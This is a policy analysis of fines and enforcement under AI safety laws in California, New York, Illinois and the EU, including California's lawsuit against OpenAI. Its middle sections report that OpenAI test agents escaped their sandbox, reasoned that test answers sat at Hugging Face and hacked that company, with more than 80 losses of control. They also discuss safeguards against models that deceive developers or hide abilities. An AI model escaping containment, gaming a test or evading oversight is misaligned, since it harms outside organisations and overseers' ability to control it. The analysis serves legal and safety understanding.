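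Developers wanted the three states' laws to match. An OpenAI representative told an Illinois Senate committee that the states could lead by "advancing aligned frameworks" (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). Illinois lawmakers estimated that the three states make up about 40% of the US AI market, enough to set a national standard in practice. When Illinois considered departing from the other two laws, some advocates worried that this would disrupt the common standard companies wanted, according to Capitol Wolf.

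This is a good argument for uniform duties across states, because a company that faces three different sets of duties has to pay for three compliance programs, but it is a weaker argument for uniform fines. New York could have kept its $30 million ceiling without requiring any developer to write another document, and a developer that complied would have paid no fine unless a court made a mistake.

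It is less clear who wanted the lower figure in California. OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but its public letter to Newsom that year warned about the cost of complying: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot" (quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The $500 million threshold addresses much of that concern, whatever the size of the fine.

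If a violation has a 30% chance of being detected, a $10 million fine deters only violations that gain the developer less than $3 million, and a $1 million fine deters only those that gain it less than $300,000. For repeat violations in New York, the cut in maximum fines lowered this threshold from $9 million to $900,000. The original fines would not have stopped the hypothetical developer described earlier from skipping tests to release a model early, which would gain it $60 million, but they might have stopped it from canceling a $2 million outside evaluation to save money.

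### Whether the ceilings are high enough

For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, $1 million is about 26 minutes of sales. Even if the state were certain to catch the early release, a single fine would take back a sixtieth of the gain. If the chance of detection were 30%, California would need to prove more than 200 separate violations to deter the release. New York or Illinois would need to prove 68, if each one after the first counted as a subsequent violation.

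Illinois Attorney General Kwame Raoul, who will enforce SB 315, acknowledged when Pritzker signed it that "one could argue 3 million is not enough" and described the fines as a start, according to CBS News' *Pritzker signs new Illinois law creating accountability for artificial intelligence developers*.

The argument that the ceilings are high enough depends on the other consequences of breaking the law. In the deterrence condition from earlier, G < p(F + L), the reputational loss L would have to exceed $199 million to deter the early release in California. A loss of that size, about 1% of the imaginary developer's annual revenue, is conceivable. A bank or a government department might refuse to buy from a company that a court had found in breach of a safety law, and investors might want an explanation before putting in more money.

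A violation could also help people who sue the developer later. A published framework records the precautions that the developer considered appropriate, so a finding that the developer ignored them would be useful evidence after an accident. All three laws leave duties and remedies under other laws intact. California was therefore able to sue OpenAI in November 2026 over incidents involving its models (California Department of Justice, 2026, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*), although the best-known of them fell outside SB 53 (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

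Nobody knows how large L is, which is the weakness of relying on reputation. Customers may care more about getting the best model than about a broken promise in a document that few of them have read. The loss is also likely to be smallest for violations that are hard to explain to the public, such as an assessment that covered too few scenarios.

Low ceilings make more sense for duties that cost little to carry out. A developer saves almost nothing by leaving a finished report off its website, so a fine of $1 million, or even $1,000 a day, can outweigh the saving. Keeping a promise about safeguards can cost far more, but the same ceiling applies. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that OpenAI has described stronger security for training and evaluating its models as causing "great cost and delays to frontier research".

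One advantage of small fines is that they are unlikely to discourage lawful work. If a compliant developer has a 2% chance of being wrongly fined $1 million, the expected cost is $20,000, compared with $4 million for the $200 million fine considered earlier. A large developer is unlikely to cancel a safety study over $20,000. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, which passed the state House 110–0. Their support suggests that they didn't expect the law to stop them from doing much they wanted to do. It is weak evidence about deterrence, since companies might support a law either because they already comply or because the fines for breaking it are small.

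Higher fines for repeat violations also partly offset the incentive to lie about skipped tests. In the earlier example, lying lowered the chance of detection from 0.3 to 0.1. Suppose courts impose the maximum fine each time and count the lie as a second violation. In California, a developer that skips the tests faces an expected penalty of $300,000 if it admits this and $200,000 (a tenth of $2 million) if it lies, so it gains by lying. In New York and Illinois, the lie adds a fine of up to $3 million, which raises the combined penalty to $4 million and the expected penalty for lying to $400,000, more than the $300,000 for being honest.

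The advantage disappears once the developer has a violation on its record. The penalty would then be $3 million for skipping the tests and another $3 million for lying about it, and lying would reduce the expected penalty from $900,000 to $600,000. A court could restore the incentive to be honest by fining the developer less than the maximum for skipping the tests. In California, lying would be more expensive only if that fine were below $500,000.

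### The reward for promising less

The laws punish a developer for breaking its own framework but let it choose most of the framework's commitments. A company that commits to three weeks of outside testing breaks the law if it stops after two, but one that commits only to "appropriate" testing could probably stop then without breaking it. Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog group the Midas Project, described the minimum SB 53 requires as adopting "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and being honest about it.

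Higher fines would make this problem worse. Suppose the imaginary developer expects a one-in-five chance that a promised test will stand in the way of a $60 million gain. With a $1 million ceiling and a detection probability of 0.3, it would break the promise if that happened, so making the promise costs it at most $60,000 in expected penalties. If the ceiling were $250 million and courts imposed the full amount, the developer would keep the promise and give up $60 million one time in five, at an expected cost of $12 million. Its lawyers would then have a much stronger reason to leave the test out of the framework. Raising the ceilings without setting minimum standards could produce frameworks that developers obey but that promise very little.

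The laws offer some protection against this. A framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer sets danger thresholds, decides whether a model is safe to release and protects unreleased models from theft. An attorney general could argue that a framework with nothing definite about one of them was not a "compliant document". New York's wording helps a little more because it requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it handles each subject, whereas California and Illinois require it to describe how it "approaches" them. New York's new AI office can also write rules, a power that the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) lists as one of the main differences from California.

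A developer that materially weakens its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This makes it embarrassing to abandon a commitment. But a developer could drop a commitment, release a model and publish the justification three weeks later. The laws don't specify which version of the framework the developer must follow in the meantime.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

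A dispute in February 2026 showed how much can depend on the wording of a safety framework. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. In its safety report on the model, OpenAI called this a precaution, because it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold but couldn't rule it out.

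*OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes the complaint that followed. The Midas Project alleged that a High cybersecurity rating required OpenAI to add safeguards against misalignment, meaning that the model might deceive its developers, sabotage safety research or hide its abilities. OpenAI didn't appear to have added these safeguards before the release. If its framework did require them, the company had broken the framework and therefore SB 53.

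OpenAI replied that the safeguards were needed only if a model combined high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and pointed out that it had explained its intended meaning in the safety report. It also said, based on indirect tests and its own experts' judgment, that the model had not shown such autonomy.

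The Midas Project doubted that OpenAI could be sure of this, since an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already led public benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI acknowledged it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, thought that the framework was clear and that OpenAI was calling it ambiguous to avoid admitting it hadn't followed its plan.

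A court would first have to decide what the framework meant. SB 53 requires courts to interpret it liberally in line with its purposes, but that requirement doesn't obviously extend to a document written by a company. Accepting unclear wording as a defense would give developers a reason to write unclearly, while reading it against them would encourage them to write precisely, though perhaps also to promise less.

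A company that fails to follow its safety framework can be fined up to $1 million, and a misleading statement about compliance could add another $1 million. For a company of OpenAI's size, either sum would matter much less than how customers and officials reacted to a finding that it had broken the law. News coverage mentioned penalties in the millions that depended on the severity and duration of the violation, but SB 53 mentions only severity, and the state would have to prove many violations to reach many millions.

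The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not confirm or deny an investigation. OpenAI said it was complying with SB 53.

There is little evidence yet on whether the penalties are making frameworks vaguer. OpenAI's explanation of GPT-5.3-Codex narrowed a promise, or at least one reading of it, when a new model tested it. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the company was rewriting its safety rules in the summer of 2026 because its AI agents had broken out of their restrictions. The new rules could well be stricter. Detecting an effect of the fines would require comparing the promises in several companies' frameworks before and after January 2026, and separating the effect of the law from that of better models and stronger competition.

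### When an honest statement turns out to be wrong

A developer can also reduce its legal risk by publishing less about what it knows. Suppose it is considering adding a rough estimate of how useful its model would be to bioweapon makers to a public report. If there is a 5% chance that a court will later find the estimate misleading, publishing it costs up to $50,000 in expected penalties. The sum is small, but the company may gain even less from publishing an estimate the law doesn't require.

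SB 53 exempts a false or misleading statement if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. New York and Illinois have the same exception. A developer that ran sensible tests, found no dangerous ability and reported this would be protected if someone discovered the ability six months later. A developer could still be fined for a claim that it believed but had no reasonable basis for.

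The exception covers only statements. It doesn't excuse a developer that fails to publish a document by mistake, overlooks a reportable incident or breaks its framework because it honestly misunderstood a promise. If California had pursued OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex, the company could have used the exception to defend its claims about compliance but not the missing safeguards. A court could still treat an honest misreading as less severe and impose a smaller fine.

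The difference seems reasonable for filings and deadlines, which a careful company can manage, but it is harder to defend for promises that depend on uncertain science. A developer that promises to add safeguards when a model becomes "autonomous" may test carefully, still get the answer wrong, and have no good-faith defense for breaking the promise. That gives it another reason to avoid such promises, or to promise specific tests instead of a correct conclusion.

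The laws also make disclosure less risky for developers. Incident reports to the state and summaries of risks from internal use are exempt from public-records requests, and a developer can amend an incident report when it learns more. Confidentiality means that reporting does less damage to a developer's reputation, but it also keeps information from the customers and investors whose reactions are supposed to make up for the small fines.

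### Later allegations and the state's response

Watchdogs and outside experts made further allegations in 2026. In July, experts again questioned whether OpenAI had put its misalignment safeguards in place, this time for models it used extensively inside the company (Fortune, 2026). The Midas Project also argued that SpaceXAI may have broken California law by not publishing transparency information, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77*, which discusses the release of the company's Grok 4.5 model. In September, the Midas Project turned to OpenAI's Astra models, claiming that the company had not published risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

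The allegations about missing documents are much easier to check. Anyone can look for a report on a company's website and compare its date with the model's release, so an outright failure to publish may be almost certain to be detected. Outsiders can rarely tell whether a company's internal safeguards meet the terms of its framework. The fines are therefore most likely to deter violations of publication duties, which are also the violations that benefit a developer least.

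California became more active in the autumn. Cheng's *Rob Bonta* (2026) reported that Attorney General Rob Bonta was "looking very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a subpoena to OpenAI about incidents involving its models and mentioned wider monitoring of the industry's compliance with state law. No court had imposed a penalty under SB 53 by early December 2026, so developers still had no example to show how often the state would sue or how it would count violations.

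In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing and to improve their cybersecurity. Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, as warning that such rules could protect established companies by raising costs for newer ones, though Kimura also thought the safeguards might be necessary. He was mostly concerned about the cost of staff, technology and internal reviews, which developers would pay however small the fines were.

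### Audits in Illinois

Illinois went further than the other states on detection. From January 1, 2028, a large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it complies with the law's rules on frameworks, transparency reports and public statements. Latham & Watkins (2026), a law firm, describes the duty as having no equivalent in California or New York. (Some news coverage mentions a one-time audit in New York, but the amended RAISE Act doesn't contain one.)

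The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. Its report must describe any material departure from the law's requirements, assess the company's internal controls and explain how the auditor reached its conclusions. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency.

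Audits could make a large difference for violations that leave no public trace. An auditor who reads the framework and asks for test records has a good chance of noticing that a promised test never happened. If audits raised the detection probability from 0.3 to 0.9, the expected penalty for a first violation would triple to $900,000, still tiny compared with a $60 million gain. But the reputational loss needed to deter the violation would fall from $199 million to about $66 million. When fines are low, audits help mainly by making customers, investors and courts more likely to learn of a violation.

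The attorney general still has to bring a case and win it before an audit finding leads to a penalty, but the finding saves the state much of the investigation. Whistleblowers can help too. California and Illinois prohibit developers from retaliating against safety staff who report violations of the law, and require large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

The low ceilings also weaken the audit requirement. A developer with a $60 million violation to hide could refuse to hire an auditor and face a penalty of at most $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. Refusing could even save money if the audit cost more than the penalty. But the missing report would be easy to notice and would give an attorney general good reason to investigate.

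The developer chooses and pays its auditor. The law forbids either side from having a financial interest in the other and bans payments that depend on the result, but an auditor who wants to be rehired next year still has a reason not to be too strict. SB 1047 would have allowed fines against auditors, whereas SB 315's main penalties apply only to developers. In the model by Bova and colleagues described earlier, private regulators worked best when they lost their payment for missing something they should have found, a rule Illinois does not have.

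TechNet, an association of technology executives, objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without established national standards. The concern is reasonable where a framework is vague, because two auditors might disagree about whether a company's testing was "appropriate", and an unfavorable report could harm a company that had done nothing wrong. More specific frameworks might make audits more consistent, but a developer can also make its audit easier to pass by promising less.

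Even an accurate audit may show little about whether a model is safe. Scott Wisor, policy director of Secure AI, a group that helped shape the bill, told Dougherty that a company could promise "A, B, C, and D", do all four and still release something risky. He wanted outside evaluators to judge a model's risks and whether it was ready for release, as well as whether its developer had followed the plan.

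New York tries to improve detection in a different way, by charging large frontier developers for the cost of administering the law. Its AI office therefore doesn't have to compete with schools and roads for its basic funding. Illinois also charges developers for administration, but neither law specifies how many investigators the money should fund.

### The possibility of a federal override

Congress could override all three laws, and SB 53 explicitly gives way wherever federal law preempts it. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, wrote after the Illinois law passed that the federal government had not challenged California's or New York's law, but that Illinois's might be more exposed because it requires annual audits. A federal challenge may therefore be most likely to target the audits, which are the states' best tool for detecting violations.

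California and New York can let developers satisfy state incident-reporting rules by following an equivalent federal rule. Illinois can let them satisfy its whole act this way, if the federal rule also requires comparable audits. In all three states, a developer that chooses this option and then breaks the federal rule also violates the state law, so the state can still fine it.

Uncertainty about an override weakens deterrence even before one happens. If the imaginary developer thinks there is a one-in-three chance that a law will disappear before the state can finish a case, the effective detection probability falls from 0.3 to 0.2. The expected penalty for a first violation then drops from $300,000 to $200,000, which would hardly affect a decision about a $60 million release. The uncertainty probably has a greater effect on preparations that take years. A developer that doubts the Illinois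 audits will survive until 2028 has less reason to start keeping the records an auditor would need.

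## California's 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over cyberattacks that its AI agents (systems that use software tools to complete tasks with little human direction) had carried out during testing. SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to report the best-known of these attacks, so the state relied on unfair competition and public nuisance law, which are older and much broader. A developer can't work out in advance what violating either will cost.

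### The July attack

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack. To get an accurate result, it switched off the filters that normally stop them from attacking computer systems, and it confined them to a network that was supposed to have no route to the open internet. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the models got out, inferred that the answers to the test might be stored at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, and broke into its systems.

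About 700 agents took part in the intrusion over roughly two and a half days, according to the state's account in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and stopped it without OpenAI's help. OpenAI says it learned that its agents were responsible only when Hugging Face told it about the attack days later. The agents gained access to five customer datasets, but Hugging Face found no effect on its customers' other data, models or applications.

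### Why SB 53 did not cover it

California officials concluded that the event did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, as Pho reported in September. The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Two plainly require an injury or death: theft of or tampering with a model's weights that hurts someone, and "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury". OpenAI lost control of its models in July, but there were no reports of injuries. A third kind is harm from a catastrophic risk, and the attack caused no harm on that scale.

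The fourth kind, which requires no injury, covers a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or ...", but only if this shows "materially increased catastrophic risk" and happens outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED reads that exception as covering OpenAI's test. That reading is debatable, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not whether its models would deceive their developer. But even if the exception didn't apply, the state would have had to prove both deception and a materially higher risk of catastrophe, so KQED's conclusion seems reasonable.

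SB 1047 would have come closer to covering the attack. Its definition of a safety incident included a model acting on its own, without a user's request, if this demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. Senator Wiener told Pho that replacing SB 1047 with the narrower law had been a mistake.

### What the state alleges

The defendants are OpenAI Group PBC, which runs the business, and the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls it. California Attorney General Bonta makes three main accusations in the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*.

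Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a "flawed and exploitable testing environment" and, in the weeks before the attack, ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. He also alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public by promising secure test environments and robust monitoring, and that it obstructed his investigation. According to Xinhua, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. Bonta says the company answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

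The Unfair Competition Law, which long predates modern AI, prohibits any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice. Public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a whole community shares. Bonta argues that the tests endanger anyone who relies on an internet-connected computer. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the state also fears for power grids, hospitals and banks.

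The complaint's title page cites these two laws but not SB 53. SB 53 could still matter, because the Unfair Competition Law lets the state treat a violation of another law as an "unlawful" practice. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of failing to set up the continuous monitoring described in its Preparedness Framework. If that description legally bound OpenAI, the failure would also violate SB 53, which carries a fine of up to $1 million. SB 53's penalty clause provides only for fines, whereas the Unfair Competition Law also lets a judge order a company to change what it does.

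OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appeared to "single out OpenAI" for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He said the company took misalignment seriously and would keep working with Bonta's office on safety standards for the whole industry. No court had ruled on the allegations by early December.

### Counting violations

The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law. This is the legal maximum, and a judge who finds a violation must impose some penalty but can choose a lower one. (Florida's consumer law, under which that state sued OpenAI over ChatGPT in June, allows up to $10,000, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).) The California statute does not define a violation, so the total depends almost entirely on what the judge decides to count:

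| What counts as one violation | Number of violations | Maximum for both defendants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each loss of control during testing | 80 | $400,000 |
| Each day that a misleading statement stayed online for a year | 365 | $1.8 million |
| Each agent that attacked Hugging Face | 700 | $3.5 million |
| Each action the agents took in that attack | 17,600 | $88 million |
| Each of a million misled customers (a hypothetical number) | 1,000,000 | $5 billion |

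Each total also assumes that the state can prove every violation against both the company and the nonprofit.

California courts have counted violations in several ways. In *People v. Superior Court (Jayhill)* (1973), a case about door-to-door encyclopedia sales, the state supreme court counted one violation for each person misled, not for each false statement. An appeal court extended this to newspaper advertising in *People v. Superior Court (Olson)* (1979), holding that a false advertisement was at least one violation, with another for each person who read it or responded to it.

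Later cases show how much the penalty depends on what the court counts as a violation. In *People v. Overstock.com* (2017), which concerned misleading price comparisons on a shopping website, the trial judge counted days instead of visitors, and the penalty came to $6.8 million. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), the judge counted individual marketing communications about pelvic mesh implants and charged $1,250 for each. The appeal court upheld $302 million of the penalty but struck out about $42 million for sales conversations because the state had no evidence of what the representatives had said in them.

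The $88 million figure looks unlikely on these precedents. A judge who followed *Jayhill* would probably treat thousands of automated steps against one victim as a single violation, or a few, much as the supreme court treated several lies told to one customer. The $400,000 and $5 billion figures are easier to defend because they correspond to different accusations. Violations would naturally be counted by incident if the accusation is unsafe testing, and by person misled or day the statement was online if it is misleading the public about safeguards.

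OpenAI's largest financial risk therefore comes from what it told people about its testing. To reach the higher figures, the state would need evidence of how many customers saw those statements. It would not have to prove that each customer relied on them, but a judge might doubt that a page about research security was addressed to ordinary chatbot subscribers.

The judge must also consider the defendant's assets and how serious, persistent and willful the misconduct was, whereas SB 53 lists only severity. The constitutional ban on excessive fines sets an outer limit. In *People ex rel. Lockyer v. R.J. Reynolds* (2005), a case about free cigarettes, the state supreme court said judges should compare a fine with penalties under similar statutes. OpenAI could point to SB 53's $1 million ceiling as evidence that legislators wanted much smaller fines for this kind of conduct.

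### Restitution, profits and court orders

Restitution would return money that OpenAI obtained from customers through the violations. The amount could be small, since OpenAI's statements about its test environments probably led few people to buy a subscription, and those who did still received a working product. The Unfair Competition Law doesn't provide for damages, so Hugging Face would have to sue separately to recover the cost of cleaning up the attack.

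Disgorgement could reach further. In *Korea Supply v. Lockheed Martin* (2003), the state supreme court held that a private plaintiff could not use the Unfair Competition Law to take profits that had never belonged to it. A 2023 statute lets the attorney general seek such profits and directs them to a fund for victims of consumer fraud. It would be hard to work out what OpenAI earned from poor monitoring. An internal test brings in no revenue, but the company may have saved money on security and released later models sooner. According to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), Bonta wrote in his newsletter that "OpenAI put growth and speed ahead of safety". To calculate the profits from doing so, the state would have to show how long better safeguards would have taken and how much money the delay would have cost the company.

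Suppose the imaginary developer from earlier gained $60 million by testing without proper containment, and the chance of detection was 0.3. Even if a court took back the whole gain, fines and reputational losses would have to exceed $140 million to make the violation unprofitable. A $400,000 penalty would add almost nothing toward that amount. If the court instead imposed a penalty for each misled customer, the total could be many times that amount.

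An order to change testing practices could cost far more than the lowest of these penalties. If releasing a model eight weeks early is worth $60 million, each day of delay costs the developer about $1.1 million, so an order that delayed its next model by ten hours would cost it more than a $400,000 fine. The order would also address the danger directly. OpenAI has said that it is building more isolated test environments, restricting internet access and adding monitoring. A court could make these changes binding and require outside checks, so that the company could not quietly drop them when a deadline approached.

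The fine for intentionally breaking such an order is only $6,000 per violation, or per day if the breach continues, but a judge can also hold a company and its officers in contempt. Writing the order is the harder problem. A judge with no background in AI would have to specify how isolated a test environment must be, and a requirement that suits current models might be useless for the next generation or block harmless experiments. The two sides could settle and write the terms themselves, which would bring in OpenAI's expertise but also let it bargain for weaker terms.

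The nuisance claim might allow the state to seek money to remove the danger, as well as an end to unsafe tests. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), an appeal court upheld most of an order that made three paint companies pay into a fund for removing lead paint from homes, and the companies eventually settled for $305 million. That lead was still on the walls, whereas an attack that has ended leaves less to clean up, so Bonta has to show that OpenAI's testing remains a threat. He relies on later discoveries that the company's agents had attacked other targets, including OpenAI's own infrastructure and foreign government databases with health information. OpenAI could answer that it has since changed its methods and that each attack harmed a particular organization, not a right shared by the whole public.

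### Consumer law as a way to fill the gaps

The best argument for the lawsuit is that legislators can't list every dangerous event in advance. The legislature included loss of control in SB 53, but required developers to report it only if it caused death or injury. Seven hundred agents could therefore attack another company without triggering the duty to report. Since the legislature left other laws in force, it arguably expected them to deal with what it had missed. Bonta compared AI to cars and toys, saying "don't build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards".

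OpenAI might argue that SB 53 deliberately left such events out and that courts should respect that choice. The argument would probably fail. The California Supreme Court held in *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999) that another statute blocks an unfair competition claim only if that statute bars the claim or clearly permits the conduct. SB 53 excuses developers from reporting some events to the state, but it does not permit them to attack other companies' computers.

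The subpoenas have already produced information that SB 53 did not. Bonta's office learned from its investigation that there had been more than 80 incidents, and the public learned this from the complaint. A coalition of attorneys general also warned OpenAI in August that it might have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws (City & State PA, 2026), and the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena that month.

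It is too early to credit the lawsuit with making testing safer. OpenAI announced its new safeguards months before the suit. According to Headwaters Wire's summary of the complaint, OpenAI also paused training of its most capable models from September 25 to October 1, starting five days before Bonta served his subpoena on September 30. The attack, the bad publicity and the threat of enforcement could each partly explain the safeguards and the pause.

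### Poor notice and the risk of silence

In June 2026, SB 53 gave developers no rule about how to isolate an agent during a test. The Unfair Competition Law offered little guidance either, since California courts have not settled on a single test of when a practice is "unfair" to consumers. Industry custom might not have helped. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has testified that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch models under test, or on written instructions to restrain them, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026). If that is the usual practice, a court that found it inadequate would be deciding after the event that most of the industry had fallen short.

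The objection is weaker for the July attack than for the lawsuit as a whole. OpenAI had switched off its models' safeguards and asked them to hack, so it could have known without a statute that an escape could hurt someone. Ariel Herbert-Voss, its first security hire, told KQED that a focus of the job had been models working their way through the infrastructure around them. The accusation about misleading statements doesn't depend on new rules either, because OpenAI chose how to describe its safeguards and was in the best position to know whether the description was true.

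The notice problem is more serious for the rest of the 80 incidents. Some may have been as harmful as the attack on Hugging Face, and others may have been brief escapes that did no damage. A developer can't know which of them a court would call unfair, and the August letter from the attorneys general came too late to guide a test in July. The range of possible penalties makes this worse. If a compliant developer thinks there is a 2% chance that a court will wrongly find it liable, its expected penalty is $8,000 on the count in the table's first row and $100 million on the count in its last. The law also has no revenue threshold, so a small laboratory not subject to SB 53's main fines could face the same claim.

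The lawsuit could discourage the kind of test that OpenAI was running. The complaint criticizes OpenAI for removing protections during experiments, but a developer can't measure how dangerous a model is with the safety filters on. A cautious legal department might cut back on such tests, and the company would then know less about its models when it released them. However, the complaint is mainly about containment and monitoring, and a court could require both without discouraging the tests.

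The suit could also make developers less willing to talk about their failures. Hugging Face had already announced that it had been hacked, but OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests and admitted responsibility. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). California sued only OpenAI, and one of the most damaging numbers in the complaint came from OpenAI's own answers to investigators.

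Suppose the imaginary developer discovers an attack that nobody has traced to it, and expects that a lawsuit would cost it $60 million, mostly through delay. If staying silent lowers the chance of a suit from 30% to 10%, it saves the developer $12 million on average. To remove that incentive, a suit that also exposed a cover-up would have to cost more than $180 million. The Unfair Competition Law can help raise the cost of concealment, because concealment may make the company's public statements misleading and so increase the number of violations. But its penalty provision doesn't guarantee a lower penalty for companies that come forward.

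Developers also risk penalties for what they say about safety. SB 53 protects a developer whose statement was wrong but reasonable and made in good faith. The Unfair Competition Law has no such exception, and the state doesn't have to prove that a company meant to deceive anyone. If 10,000 customers read an honest but misleading estimate, the maximum penalty for one defendant is $25 million. A 5% chance of that penalty has an expected cost of $1.25 million, which is 25 times the expected cost of the same statement under SB 53, even if SB 53 had no good-faith exception. This gives developers good reason to publish only what SB 53 requires.

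Staying silent is also risky, because Bonta's complaint lists the gap between 80 incidents and 27 disclosures as part of the alleged misconduct. Four days before the state sued, Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other groups filed their own suit, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), against Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceX and OpenAI. Private plaintiffs can't collect civil penalties under this law, and since 2004 they have had to show that they lost money or property. Still, competitors that disclosed less than OpenAI may also have to defend their testing in court.

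Clearer rules would reduce the notice problem without giving up enforcement. Constantin reports that OpenAI's August proposal to extend SB 53 to training and testing would define a serious incident as conduct that could get past another organization's security and compromise its confidential information. The July attack would have met that definition, but an agent that disrupted a hospital's computers without compromising confidential information might not. Developers would know before a test what to watch for, and the state could reserve the Unfair Competition Law for false statements and dangers the definition missed.

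## The EU AI Act: fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover

The EU's AI Act caps each fine at a share of the company's revenue, so a developer can work out the maximum in advance, whereas under California's consumer law the size of a penalty depends on what a judge decides to count. For the imaginary developer with $20 billion in revenue, the 3% ceiling is $600 million. That is three times the penalty needed to deter an early release worth $60 million to the developer, if the chance of detection is 30%. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these rules through its AI Office. The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose AI models since August 2, 2026, and had announced no fine by early December.

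### What Article 101 allows

The official text, which appears online as the European Commission's *Article 101*, lets the Commission fine a provider (the Act's word for a developer that puts a model on the market) that intentionally or negligently:

- breaks the Act's rules for general-purpose AI models
- fails to answer a request for documents or information, or gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer
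- fails to carry out a measure that the Commission has requested, such as withdrawing a model
- fails to give the Commission access to a model for an evaluation

The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The two are equal at a turnover of €500 million.

The law sets one ceiling of 3% of turnover or €15 million for all four acts, but commentaries disagree about the second and fourth. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) puts the maximum for refusing information or access at 1% of turnover or €7.5 million. The mistake is easy to make, because Article 99 uses those lower figures for misleading answers to national authorities, and the Digital Services Act (the EU's law on online platforms) also has a 1% ceiling for obstruction.

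The difference affects whether a developer with something to hide will cooperate. Suppose an evaluation would certainly reveal a violation for which the Commission would impose the full $600 million. If the ceiling for refusing access were 1%, the developer could refuse, pay at most $200 million and save at least $400 million. Under the actual text, the Commission can fine the refusal as heavily as the violation. It might still choose a smaller fine for the refusal, since it would have no proof of what the developer was hiding.

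Article 101 sets no lower ceiling for small firms. Article 99 caps their fines at the lower of the percentage and the fixed amount, but this relief covers only fines "referred to in this Article" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Chapter XII*). The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments, extended similar relief to somewhat larger companies under Article 99 but left Article 101 unchanged. A start-up with an annual turnover of €10 million that publishes its own general-purpose model could therefore be fined up to €15 million, one and a half times its turnover.

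The Commission would have to justify such a fine as proportionate. It must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the violation, and any commitments the provider has made to the Commission or under a code of practice. The text doesn't specify how those commitments affect the fine. Signing a code might reduce it, but breaking a commitment made under the code might increase it.

Before fining a provider, the European Commission must send it the preliminary findings and let it respond. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) gives the provider at least 21 days and 50 pages, plus annexes. The provider can then challenge the fine in the EU Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase it.

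The requirement of intent or negligence protects honest developers more broadly than SB 53's exception for good-faith statements. A developer that tested carefully and still missed a danger should escape a fine. But this protection depends on what the Commission considers careful, and there are no decided cases under the Act to guide developers.

### Turnover as the base for a fine

Turnover is easier to establish than the profit from a violation or the harm it might have caused. A fine based on turnover also grows with the company and, at 3%, is small enough for most companies to pay. Unlike the penalty in California's vetoed SB 1047, it doesn't shrink when computing gets cheaper.

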